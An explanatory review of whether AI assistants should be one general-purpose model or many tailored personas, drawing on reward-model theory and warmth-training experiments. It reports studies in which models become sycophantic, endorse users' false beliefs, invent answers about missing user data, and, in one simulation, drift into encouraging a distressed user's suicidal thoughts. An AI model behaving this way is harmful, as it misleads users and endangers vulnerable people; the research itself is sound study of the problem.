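# One general-purpose AI assistant or many tuned personas: effects on accuracy, helpfulness and personalisation

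## What a persona is and how an assistant can be tailored

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model (a program that produces text) that a company has trained to answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. A *general-purpose assistant* is one model with one default character, offered to all users. A company can also adapt the assistant to the user, for example by offering a cheerful version and a blunt one, or by storing notes about each user and giving them to the model with every question. *Personalisation* is any change to a model's answers that depends on who is asking.

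Tailoring an assistant is attractive because people want different things from an answer. But an assistant tuned to suit one person may give that person worse information, or give it with the wrong degree of confidence. The severity of this risk depends on what the company changes and how deep the change goes.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of books, articles, forum threads and code. People wrote nearly all of that text, and much of it is about people, so predicting it well requires some understanding of how different people talk and what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pre-trained model to an author who has to understand the characters in a story, and treats the assistant as one such character.

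A model at this stage has no settled character. Developers can give it one by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's lines. In 2021 Askell and colleagues did this by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the real question.

The second stage, post-training, makes the character lasting by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Part of this stage is *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They often also train a second model, called a *reward model*, on human choices between answers, then use it to score the assistant's answers during training. Some companies also write down the character they want. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes at length the values and behaviour the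 company hopes its model will have. Anthropic uses the text in training and acknowledges that the model's outputs might not always match it.

A *persona* is the character a model presents through its tone, values and, sometimes, stated beliefs. The default Assistant is one of many personas the same model can present. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and bard. To compare the roles, they collected 1,200 answers for each, kept those that were in character, and averaged the model's internal activity across them. In all three models, the main dimension along which the roles differed ran from fantastical characters to sober professional ones. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end, close to *generalist*.

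Lu and colleagues found much the same map when they fed the answers to a version of Gemma 2 27B that had not gone through post-training. So post-training seems to select an existing region of the map, and the model can still move to the others. Requests for code or how-to advice kept the models near their default. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings moved them away from it, and in one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. These models are modest by the standards of late 2026, and a commercial assistant may drift less.

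Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view with a different method in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*. They ran a small set of examples of a persona through a model, identified the weights that mattered most for those examples, and switched off the rest. The reduced model fitted the persona better than the full model did when prompted to play it. However, the method did not cleanly separate INFJ and INFP, two neighbouring Myers-Briggs personality types.

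### Style, values and factual claims

Antibiotics do not cure colds, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Suppose three people ask an assistant whether they do. One is a nurse, another is an anxious parent with a coughing three-year-old, and the third is convinced that antibiotics do cure colds, having taken them twice and got better both times.

The assistant can give the nurse two sentences in clinical vocabulary, perhaps with a note on bacterial complications that might justify a prescription. It can give the parent a slower, kinder answer, explaining that most colds clear up on their own and listing the signs that call for a doctor. It might first tell the third user that the belief is understandable, since colds usually go away whatever one takes, and then give a plain no. These answers differ in *style*, which covers tone, length, vocabulary, order and, to some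 extent, which true things to mention.

*Values* matter when the facts don't settle a question. The parent might next ask whether to press the doctor for an antibiotic prescription just in case. Unneeded antibiotics can cause side effects in the child, and they help resistant bacteria spread among other people. Two well-informed assistants might disagree about how much weight to give the risk to strangers, and how far to defer to the parent's judgement, without either being wrong.

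If two assistants contradict each other on a *factual claim*, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, at least one of them is wrong, so the "no" has to be the same for all three users. The stated certainty has to match too. Telling the nurse that antibiotics do not help and the convinced user that they may not help means making two different claims. Omissions can do similar damage, since an answer that left out the list of warning signs for the parent might be true in every sentence and still leave the parent worse informed.

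*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or good judgement call for disagreement. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) states that the factual part of an answer to an objective question should not change with the way the user phrases the question. Under the Spec, the model may empathise with someone's reasons for a belief, but it may not tell white lies, even to calm a person down.

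OpenAI also ranks these rules by authority. Hints in the conversation or in the user's history can override the lowest rules, which it calls guidelines. In OpenAI's own consumer products, personalisation may never override anything higher. The rule against sycophancy ranks above the guidelines, so a stored profile should not be able to switch it off. The advice on expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, so the assistant has some room to state the same fact with different degrees of confidence to different users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with its successor of October 2026 and found the top-level principles, including the limit on personalisation, unchanged. These rules describe what OpenAI intends. It wrote in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow them, and outside companies that build on those models need not adopt the limit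 on personalisation.

### Accuracy, helpfulness and calibration

*Accuracy* is the share of questions with a checkable answer that the model gets right. *Helpfulness* is how well an answer serves what the person is trying to do. Researchers mostly measure helpfulness by asking users or paid raters which of two answers they prefer, because there is no answer key. The three answers about colds are equally accurate, but the nurse would probably find the clinical version more helpful than the parent's, and the parent might well feel the opposite.

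*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives 90% confidence for each answer, and gets 70 right. Its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A second model that gets the same 70 right but gives 70% confidence for each answer is equally accurate but much safer to use, because its users know that roughly three in ten answers will be wrong.

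Models usually give different levels of confidence to different questions. Researchers therefore sort the answers into groups by confidence, measure the gap in each group, and take an average weighted by group size:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. If the first model also answered 100 questions at 60% confidence and got 60 right, its error would be half of 20 plus half of zero, or 10 percentage points. The formula uses only the size of each gap, not its direction, so overconfidence on some questions cannot cancel underconfidence on others.

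In ordinary conversation, an assistant rarely states its confidence as a number. By default, OpenAI's models are meant to express doubt in everyday words, such as "I think" for an answer with a decent chance of being wrong. Calibration therefore depends partly on tone, and a change of persona can disturb it. For example, a breezy persona that drops "I think" sounds more confident without knowing any more. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Removing a hedge moves an answer up one place if it is right and down one place if it is wrong.

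### Four ways to tailor an assistant

The deepest way to tailor an assistant is to train each persona into the weights of a separate model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three openly available models with 11 example personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones, and reported that training shaped character more effectively than instructions in a prompt. According to Ye and colleagues, fine-tuning takes hours to days. Each persona also needs its own copy of the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes if the model has 70 billion weights at two bytes each. Testing is the larger burden. Developers have to repeat the full set of tests for accuracy, calibration and safety on every model, because training may have changed more than they intended.

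An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model. The developer freezes the original model and trains only the adapter, so one copy of the model can serve many personas. In the common design, LoRA, a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights (16 million numbers) is adjusted by adding the product of two thin tables, one 4,000 by 128 and the other 128 by 4,000, which together hold about 1 million numbers. Training an adapter takes little enough computing that each user can have their own. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, trained one for each of 50 users of a small model, and all the study's experiments took about 14 hours on a single graphics processor.

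But an adapter for each user also means a slightly different model for each user, and Deng's results suggest that a single score for personalisation would miss serious faults. Deng compared the adapters with retrieval, in which software searches a user's past conversations and gives the model the relevant passages. The adapters imitated a user's writing style better. But when a question concerned something the history never mentioned, the retrieval version correctly reported the omission 99.0% of the time, while the adapter version did so 8.7% of the time and tended to make up a plausible answer instead. Part of this difference arose because only the retrieval version was instructed to admit when information was missing. With a matching instruction, the adapters reached 53.3%. On a second model, the adapters' advantage in style almost disappeared and their disadvantage on missing information,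 with matching instructions, grew, so the problem with missing information is the more robust finding.

A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message, such as an order to be brief and a little dry. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. A company can package several system prompts as preset personalities. Adding one takes little more than writing the prompt, and it takes effect at once. However, prompting produces a shallower persona than fine-tuning. When Ye and colleagues tested how well Llama 2 13B's answers fitted a power-seeking character, prompting scored 41.0% and fine-tuning 64.0%. Their method of switching off weights, which takes minutes, scored up to 56.5%. Each personality must be tested separately, so testing five on 1,000 questions produces 5,000 answers to grade.

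The lightest way to tailor an assistant is to keep its persona and add information about the user. A *user profile* is a set of stored facts, such as age, job or opinions, that the product gives the model along with a question. *Memory* works the same way with past conversations or summaries of them. In OpenAI's example, a model asked about the roster of "the giants" should ask which team the user means, unless its memory shows that the user is a San Francisco Giants fan.

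Profiles and memory need storage and search but no training. They can't be tested thoroughly, because each user's notes are different and keep growing. With five personalities and 100 sample profiles, a 1,000-question test requires 500,000 answers, and the sample profiles are still guesses at what real users' notes will contain. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a subsection on the use of memories and other context in October 2026. In Mowshowitz's summary, models should draw on a user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request.

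A company can combine these methods. If it offers several personas, it also needs *routing*, which means choosing the persona that answers each user or question. Users can pick from a menu, or software can decide. If the software sends the nurse to a persona meant for anxious parents, the answer about colds will be condescending. If it sends the convinced user to a persona that shares the user's belief, the answer will be false.

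### The case for many personas and the case for one

The argument for many personas is that no default suits everybody, and that an assistant can adapt everything except the facts to its user. Joanne Jang, of OpenAI's model behaviour team, told The Verge that the company cannot build one model whose standards of behaviour the whole world will love, as The Decoder reported. An answer pitched at a nurse is little use to a parent, and one pitched halfway between them may serve neither. A default character also carries values, so a company that offers only one applies its own choices to every user, including people whose religion, culture or politics would lead them to weigh things differently. Tailoring might even help correct false beliefs, since a user convinced of one may take a correction better from a voice that feels sympathetic.

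The argument for a single assistant is largely that its behaviour is easier to predict. Developers can test one character far more thoroughly than fifty, and they need to fix a fault only once. OpenAI gives predictability as a reason for writing down default behaviour. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world have begun to publish documents on how their models should behave, and outsiders can hold a company to such a document more easily when there is only one character to check against it. People who favour a single assistant can also doubt that style can be changed without affecting substance. Warmth and agreement often go together in human conversation, and a model that learned from human conversation may pick up both together. The parent who wants a gentler answer can also ask the same assistant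 for one.

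## What theory says about one model serving people who disagree

A company that offers everyone the same assistant must decide whose preferences the assistant will follow. Much of that choice happens in the reward model, which scores answers during training. Theorists can work out how a scoring method affects a population whose members disagree, and how much a set of personas could improve on a single assistant. Their results hold only for the populations they assume. Surveys are needed to measure how much real users disagree, and training experiments to measure how much a persona reduces accuracy.

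### How one reward model handles disagreement

To build a reward model, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same question and records which answer each person picks. The reward model learns to give every answer a score, r, that predicts the picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))) over all pairs. The developer then trains the assistant to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback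 (RLHF).

The formula has a score for each answer but no term for the person choosing. If 70 out of 100 people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, the formula fits best when the blunt answer's score is higher by 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70/30. The difference would be the same if all 100 people had the same taste and each picked the blunt answer 70% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility of a "mythical user", who need not resemble anyone in the population.

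With more than two answers, the scores favour compromise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores rank answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is how often people prefer it to an alternative drawn at random. Suppose 51% of users rank a blunt answer first, a balanced one second and a gentle one last, while 49% put balanced first, gentle second and blunt last. The blunt answer beats each of the others 51% of the time. The balanced answer beats the blunt one 49% of the time and the gentle one 100% of the time, so it averages 74.5% and gets the highest score. That may be a sensible compromise, though critics of the Borda count say it rewards blandness. The winner also depends on which answers are compared. Without the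 gentle answer, which nobody ranks first, the blunt one would win.

Training then magnifies any lead one answer has in the scores. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) calculates that RLHF in effect raises the population's preferences to the 10th or even the 100th power. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and people split 60 to 40 between them, the 10th power turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into about 58 to 1, and the assistant gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. The same effect makes models highly confident in almost everything they produce, right or wrong, so a single default assistant is not automatically well calibrated either.

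### When averaging fails

In a simple example, users value two answers, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 60% of users, A is worth 0.55 and B is worth 0.45, so they slightly prefer A. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The average value is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.33 for A and 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.67 for B. If the company can give only one answer, B provides about twice as much value on average.

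Whether the reward model scores B above A depends on how noisily people choose. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's choices follow a personal Bradley-Terry formula, which replaces the scores with the user's true values and multiplies the difference between them by a temperature parameter, β. Although β is called a temperature, a high value means little noise. At β = 50, a user who slightly prefers A picks it 99.3% of the time, and a user who strongly prefers B practically always picks B. A is therefore chosen in about 60% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.993), and the assistant learns to give the worse answer. At β = 10, users with the slight preference pick A only 73% of the time, so A is chosen in about 44% of comparisons and B gets the higher score. The higher score switches from A to B when β falls below about 16.

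Noise in people's choices helps here because it reflects how strongly they feel. People who barely care choose almost at random, so their choices partly cancel out, while people who care a lot choose the same way every time. When choices are nearly noiseless, a slight preference counts for as much as a strong one, and the reward model reflects only how many people prefer each answer. Averaging therefore fails when the majority has weak preferences, the minority has strong ones, and the comparisons don't record how much anyone cares. If both groups cared equally, A would be the best single answer, although 40% of users would still get the one they didn't want.

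According to Halpern and colleagues, a developer can, under some assumptions, work out how preferences are distributed across the population from only two comparisons per person. How long a person takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio:

distortion = best average value that any single policy can reach / average value that the trained policy reaches

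A policy is a rule for answering that may choose between answers at random. A training method's distortion is the highest value of this ratio over all possible populations, given unlimited comparisons. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. In the example above, an assistant that always gave A would have a ratio of 0.67/0.33, or about 2.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

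(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which comes to 1.08 when β is 1, 5 when β is 10 and 25 when β is 50. The proof uses a population whose comparisons are useless. For β = 10, imagine that just under 5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 95% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. With groups of these sizes, every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. The special answer is worth five times as much as any other on average, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. With many answers to choose from, the developer will almost certainly miss it.

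Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. If there is no limit on how far training can move the assistant from the starting model, the distortion for large β is at least about β. The distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 25 when β is 10. Developers normally limit the movement, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In the case that Gölz and colleagues construct, nearly all the comparisons involve one popular answer that the assistant can hardly ever give. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of the other two answers wrong, which are the ones the assistant has to choose between.

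A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum with or without the limit. It uses no scores and trains the assistant so that no permitted alternative would win more than half of the comparisons against it. If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, the assistant gives each answer some of the time.

All of these are worst-case results, and the exponential one is the least reliable guide to practice. It requires comparison data that look very different from the assistant's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, who include one of the 2025 authors, also focus on this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips the scores, and describe RLHF in their subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

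### What tailoring can add

Distortion compares an assistant with the best single policy, which may not be very good if the population is divided. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example. Half of users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. Any single policy, including tossing a coin, gives users an average value of 1/2. A system that knows which answer each user prefers, and gives that answer, achieves an average of 1.

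The gain from tailoring depends on knowing something relevant about the user. Brodkey and colleagues prove that tailoring does not improve the worst-case bound if the available information about users is unrelated to their preferences. They also tested a method that learns one policy for several overlapping groups, using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have been worth 8% more than what this method delivered, compared with 28% more than what Nash learning for the whole population delivered.

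Serving a small group well requires more comparisons in total, because the error depends on how many of the group's members contribute one. A group that makes up 1% of users needs about 50 times as many comparisons across all users as a group that makes up half of them.

### Several reward models in place of one

A company can preserve disagreement by training a few reward models that score answers differently and building a persona on each. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such an ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two answers, the weighted share of reward models that score one higher equals the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 70% of people prefer the blunter of two answers. If a single reward model scores it higher, the model share is 100%, a squared error of 0.09. If two of three equally weighted models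 score it higher, the share is 67%, a squared error of about 0.001.

The ensemble can be small, since a developer needs on the order of 1/ε reward models to bring the average squared error down to ε, however large the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one. They train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, and readjust the weights each time. They tested this on four datasets with several ratings for each pair of answers, although in one dataset the ratings came from models instead of people. On new questions, two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model with fixed preferences could, and the gains faded at around six.

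That supports offering a short menu of personas rather than one per user. Halpern and colleagues also prefer a small ensemble because extreme personalisation could reinforce biases and create echo chambers. But many mixtures of opinion produce the same vote shares, so the reward models in an ensemble may not correspond to any real group of users.

Pairwise calibration means matching raters' opinions, whether or not they are correct, so it differs from the calibration of factual confidence. If 30% of raters believed that antibiotics cure colds, a perfectly calibrated ensemble would give 30% of its weight to reward models that score the false answer higher.

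Researchers distinguish several ways an ensemble can serve users. Under *Overton pluralism*, the assistant presents the range of reasonable views on a question. Under *steerable pluralism*, it adopts one perspective to suit the user or situation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism. Under *distributional pluralism*, the assistant's answers across requests occur in the same proportions as the population's.

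*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these aims need different evidence. To test a steerable model, for instance, researchers have to check that it represents the requested perspective faithfully, not just that its answer changes.

Distributional pluralism is useful for creative work, where people want variety, but it is a poor way to satisfy individuals. If 60% of users want one persona and 40% want another, drawing the persona at random in those proportions gives 52% of users what they want (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Giving everyone the majority's persona satisfies 60%.

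### Learning one user's tastes

Adapting to each individual means learning what that person wants, usually from very few choices, so most methods share part of the learning between users. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a model in which every answer has a set of features, such as length and formality, and each user has a weight for each feature. An answer's value to a user is the weighted sum of its features. The system has to learn both the features and the weights from users' choices alone.

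Kang proves that this works well only if users differ in the right ways. Suppose everyone cares about length and formality in the same proportion. Their choices then reveal only a combined score, and no amount of data can separate the two features. The features can be separated if some users care mainly about length and others mainly about formality. In general, the users' weights must span every direction in the space of features that could change somebody's best answer. If they do, a simple method that always acts on its current best estimate has a bounded total error, however long it runs. Otherwise, the total error of every method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

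Logarithmic growth is slow (the logarithm of a million is only twice that of a thousand), so a lack of diversity need not be disastrous. The theory is more useful as a guide to whom to recruit, since a thousand raters with the same priorities may leave gaps that a dozen varied ones would fill. Kang's tests are simulations. In the main one, with ten artificial users and ten features, errors came early and then nearly stopped. The theory also assumes that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by a clear margin, which is doubtful when two answers differ only in tone. Kang acknowledges that experiments with real personalised methods have given mixed results, with the non-personalised version doing as well or better in some.

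*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a practical method that extracts a shared set of preference directions from anonymous feedback, then needs only a few questions to build a reward function for a new user.

### The case for learning individual preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that companies should stop aiming at an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model that learns from their pooled choices becomes direct and suits the minority badly. If the model also matches 60% of users on formality and 60% on length, and these tastes are independent, it matches only 22% of users on all three. Gârbacea adds that the raters are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, so the average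 leaves out many of the model's users.

Gârbacea also answers the main objections. Against the claim that current assistants are good enough, Gârbacea argues that satisfied users have nothing to compare them with, and that overall satisfaction hides minorities who are badly served. On cost, Gârbacea points out that existing software can serve thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. To address the worry that nobody could hold a company to account for a billion different assistants, Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, format and level of expertise may vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety-critical information stay the same for everyone.

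Gârbacea's reply on manipulation is weaker. Gârbacea argues that a uniform assistant also manipulates people, by making them more alike. That may be true, but a detailed profile gives a manipulator specific information to use that a uniform assistant doesn't provide. Gârbacea concedes this in a later discussion of risks.

A more basic difficulty is that all the results above start from the value users place on an answer, which may not depend on whether the answer is true. Someone convinced that antibiotics cure colds may place a high value on being told that they do, and a method that maximises value will produce that answer. Gârbacea's boundary rules this out, but it is an extra rule that does not follow from the theory of preferences. The boundary is also unclear on one important point, because Gârbacea treats a taste for confident assertions and a taste for acknowledged uncertainty as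 equally legitimate. The certainty an answer expresses is part of its factual claim, so it should stay the same for everyone.

Each user also provides little data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, warns that a model trained only on one user's feedback may overfit to past judgements and amplify extreme preferences. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, found a related problem. They had a language model write up to 30 candidate texts in a user's style and used a reward model to pick the best. They measured quality by overlap with the user's own writing. On product reviews, reward models trained separately for each user correlated slightly better with this measure on average than one shared model did (0.43 against 0.40). But the personal reward model was close to useless for 25% of users, while the shared model was not that poor for any user and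 picked better texts overall.

Zhang and He chose the 20 users with the longest histories for this task, so results may be worse for ordinary users, and the sample is very small. They got better results by having the reward model estimate its own uncertainty and learn less from examples it could not predict. With 30 candidates, this closed 51% to 84% of the gap between random and perfect picking, depending on the task. The experiments measure resemblance to a person's writing, not satisfaction with an assistant's answers.

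### A break-even calculation

A good set of personas helps only if users get the right one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area. Newer models may do better, and judging answers is not quite the same task as choosing a persona, but an error rate of around 24% is a reasonable figure to try.

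Suppose that one assistant satisfies 60% of users, and that two personas between them satisfy everyone who gets the right one. Let e be the share of users who get the wrong persona, and assume that they are all dissatisfied. Let p be the share of answers that the personas spoil with factual errors the single assistant would not have made. The personas then satisfy (1 − e) × (1 − p) of users:

| Routing error | No accuracy penalty | 5% penalty | 10% penalty | 20% penalty |
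|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 72% |
| 24% | 76% | 72% | 68% | 61% |
| 40% | 60% | 57% | 54% | 48% |

Without an accuracy penalty, the personas beat the single assistant as long as fewer than 40% of users get the wrong persona. If 24% do, the personas stay ahead until the accuracy penalty reaches 21%. On these numbers, personas seem a fairly safe choice.

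The total doesn't show that some users end up worse off. With a 24% routing error and no accuracy penalty, about 30% of all users gain a suitable assistant, and about 14% lose the suitable one they would have had. Gârbacea calls personalisation a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that it helps some people and harms nobody. That is true only if routing is perfect or users can easily switch back.

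Users can also ask for a different style. If half of the dissatisfied users in each system do so and get it, the single assistant satisfies 80% of users and the personas satisfy 88%. An accuracy penalty of 9% then cancels the personas' gain, compared with 21% without such requests.

The calculation so far treats a factual error as no worse than an unwelcome tone, which is wrong for medical questions. If each error does ten times as much harm as a satisfying answer does good, then with a 24% routing error and nobody asking for a change of style, the personas break even at an accuracy penalty of just 1.5%. The case for personas therefore depends much more on preserving factual accuracy than on perfect routing.

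### A matching persona or several viewpoints

An assistant can set out several views instead of guessing which one suits a user. This needs no profile or routing, and it shows users that other people disagree with them. The main drawback is that the answer takes longer to read. In the example above, an answer with both views satisfies everyone willing to read it. It therefore satisfies more users than matching personas with a 24% routing error if fewer than 24% of users find the longer answer unsatisfying.

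Training can teach a model to cover several perspectives in one concise answer. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), models trained this way outperformed larger models that relied on prompting alone, as well as a system that merged the answers of models trained on six different bodies of text. Without a length limit, the comparison models wrote substantially longer answers.

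Whether an assistant should use a persona matched to each user or present several viewpoints depends on what users disagree about. A matching persona makes sense for style, since few people want the same explanation in several tones. Several viewpoints are more useful when values are at stake, as when a parent wonders whether to press a doctor for antibiotics just in case. On factual questions, a second viewpoint can do harm. For example, including the claim that antibiotics cure colds would create a false impression of balance. Overton pluralism would exclude that claim because it covers only reasonable views.

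*Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, an undated draft review, argues more broadly for showing several personas side by side. It claims that a single polished voice discourages people from thinking for themselves, narrows their political views and flattens cultural differences, and that visible disagreement would counter all three. The review offers no new experiment, and it cites evidence that users prefer and trust overly agreeable models, so they may not welcome the disagreement. It also notes that most work on pluralistic AI relies on automated scores or expert judgement rather than user studies, so it is unclear how many people would find a second opinion worth reading.

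## Experiments that train a model into a warmer personality

The break-even point between one assistant and several personas depends on how many errors a persona adds, which has to be measured experimentally. Researchers can do this by fine-tuning a finished model on answers written in a different tone, then asking the original and retrained versions the same questions. Two teams have done this for warmth, a trait many companies already try to build into their assistants. They disagree about how much of the resulting increase in errors comes from the warmth.

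### Making five models warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models from 2024 to be warmer: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o ("8B" means 8 billion weights). They defined warmth as how much a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. They expected warmth to have a drawback, because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other.

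The training material came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. The team sorted the conversations into six types, including factual questions, creative writing, technical help and refusals, and drew equally from each to get 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers. GPT-4o then rewrote every answer as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance and an informal "we". The team told it to keep the facts exactly as they were, and compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals to check that it had.

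The researchers trained each model on the rewritten conversations and tested the version saved after two passes through the data, because warmth rose steeply up to that point and then levelled off. They scored warmth with software that compares how likely a text is to follow phrases like "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models' answers warmer than the originals'.

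### More errors, especially with sad users

The team tested the models on four sets of questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the team reworded so that the patient was a relative of the user, such as a brother or wife. The team used 500 questions from each of these three sets. The fourth set had 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

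| Question set | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, an increase of about 60% relative to each task's original rate. The plain average of the four rows is 6.8 points. The 7.43 figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that pools all the answers, which gives the short disinformation set less weight.

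The Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of asking models whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing an interesting response that can sometimes provide relief.

The team then added a sentence or two to each question to suggest the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model, or how much was at stake. The gap between the warm and original models widened from 7.43 to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, and narrowed to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference on average.

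In another version of the test, the user suggested a wrong answer. This raised the original models' error rate, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than theirs. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports a gap of 7.6 points when the user states no belief, so the additional sycophancy accounts for about 3.4 of the 11 points. Warmth training raised the error rate of GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models, from 8% to 12% on plain questions and from 11% to 17% when the user suggested a wrong answer.

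These are large penalties for a change of tone. In the earlier break-even calculation, in which 24% of users get the wrong persona, a penalty of about 7% would still leave the personas better than the single assistant if a factual error did no more harm than an unwelcome tone, but much worse if an error did ten times as much harm. The study measured only accuracy, not whether the warm models also became worse calibrated.

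### Why the abstract gives a higher figure

The 2026 paper's abstract reports that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but does not explain how this fits with the average rise of 7.43 points for a plain question. The abstract's range seems to describe the bad cases, based on the results for individual models in the 2025 version. Those results cover 18 situations for each model: a plain question or one with any of eight added cues, each with and without a false belief. Errors rose by at least 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and situation. The largest rise was 27.5 points, for Qwen 32B with a user who was both sad and mistaken.

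Nearly all the increases in error rate above 10 points occurred in two models, Mistral-Small and Qwen 32B. On plain questions, warmth training raised the error rate by 15.1 points for Mistral-Small and 9.7 for Qwen, compared with 4.8 for Llama 70B, 4.1 for GPT-4o and 0.2 for Llama 8B.

The effect of users' sadness is just as uneven. It roughly doubled the accuracy loss for Qwen and Llama 70B, and raised it from almost nothing to 13 points for Llama 8B. But the loss shrank from 15 points to 9 for Mistral-Small, and from 4 to 2 for GPT-4o. So the finding that warm models do worst with sad users holds for three of the five models, and not for GPT-4o, the strongest.

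### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. They gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but their error rate was still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length.

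The marking is unlikely to explain the result either. GPT-4o marked the answers and had instructions to accept any that contained the right information, so a warm answer did not fail just for being vague or chatty. Its marks matched one human rater's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

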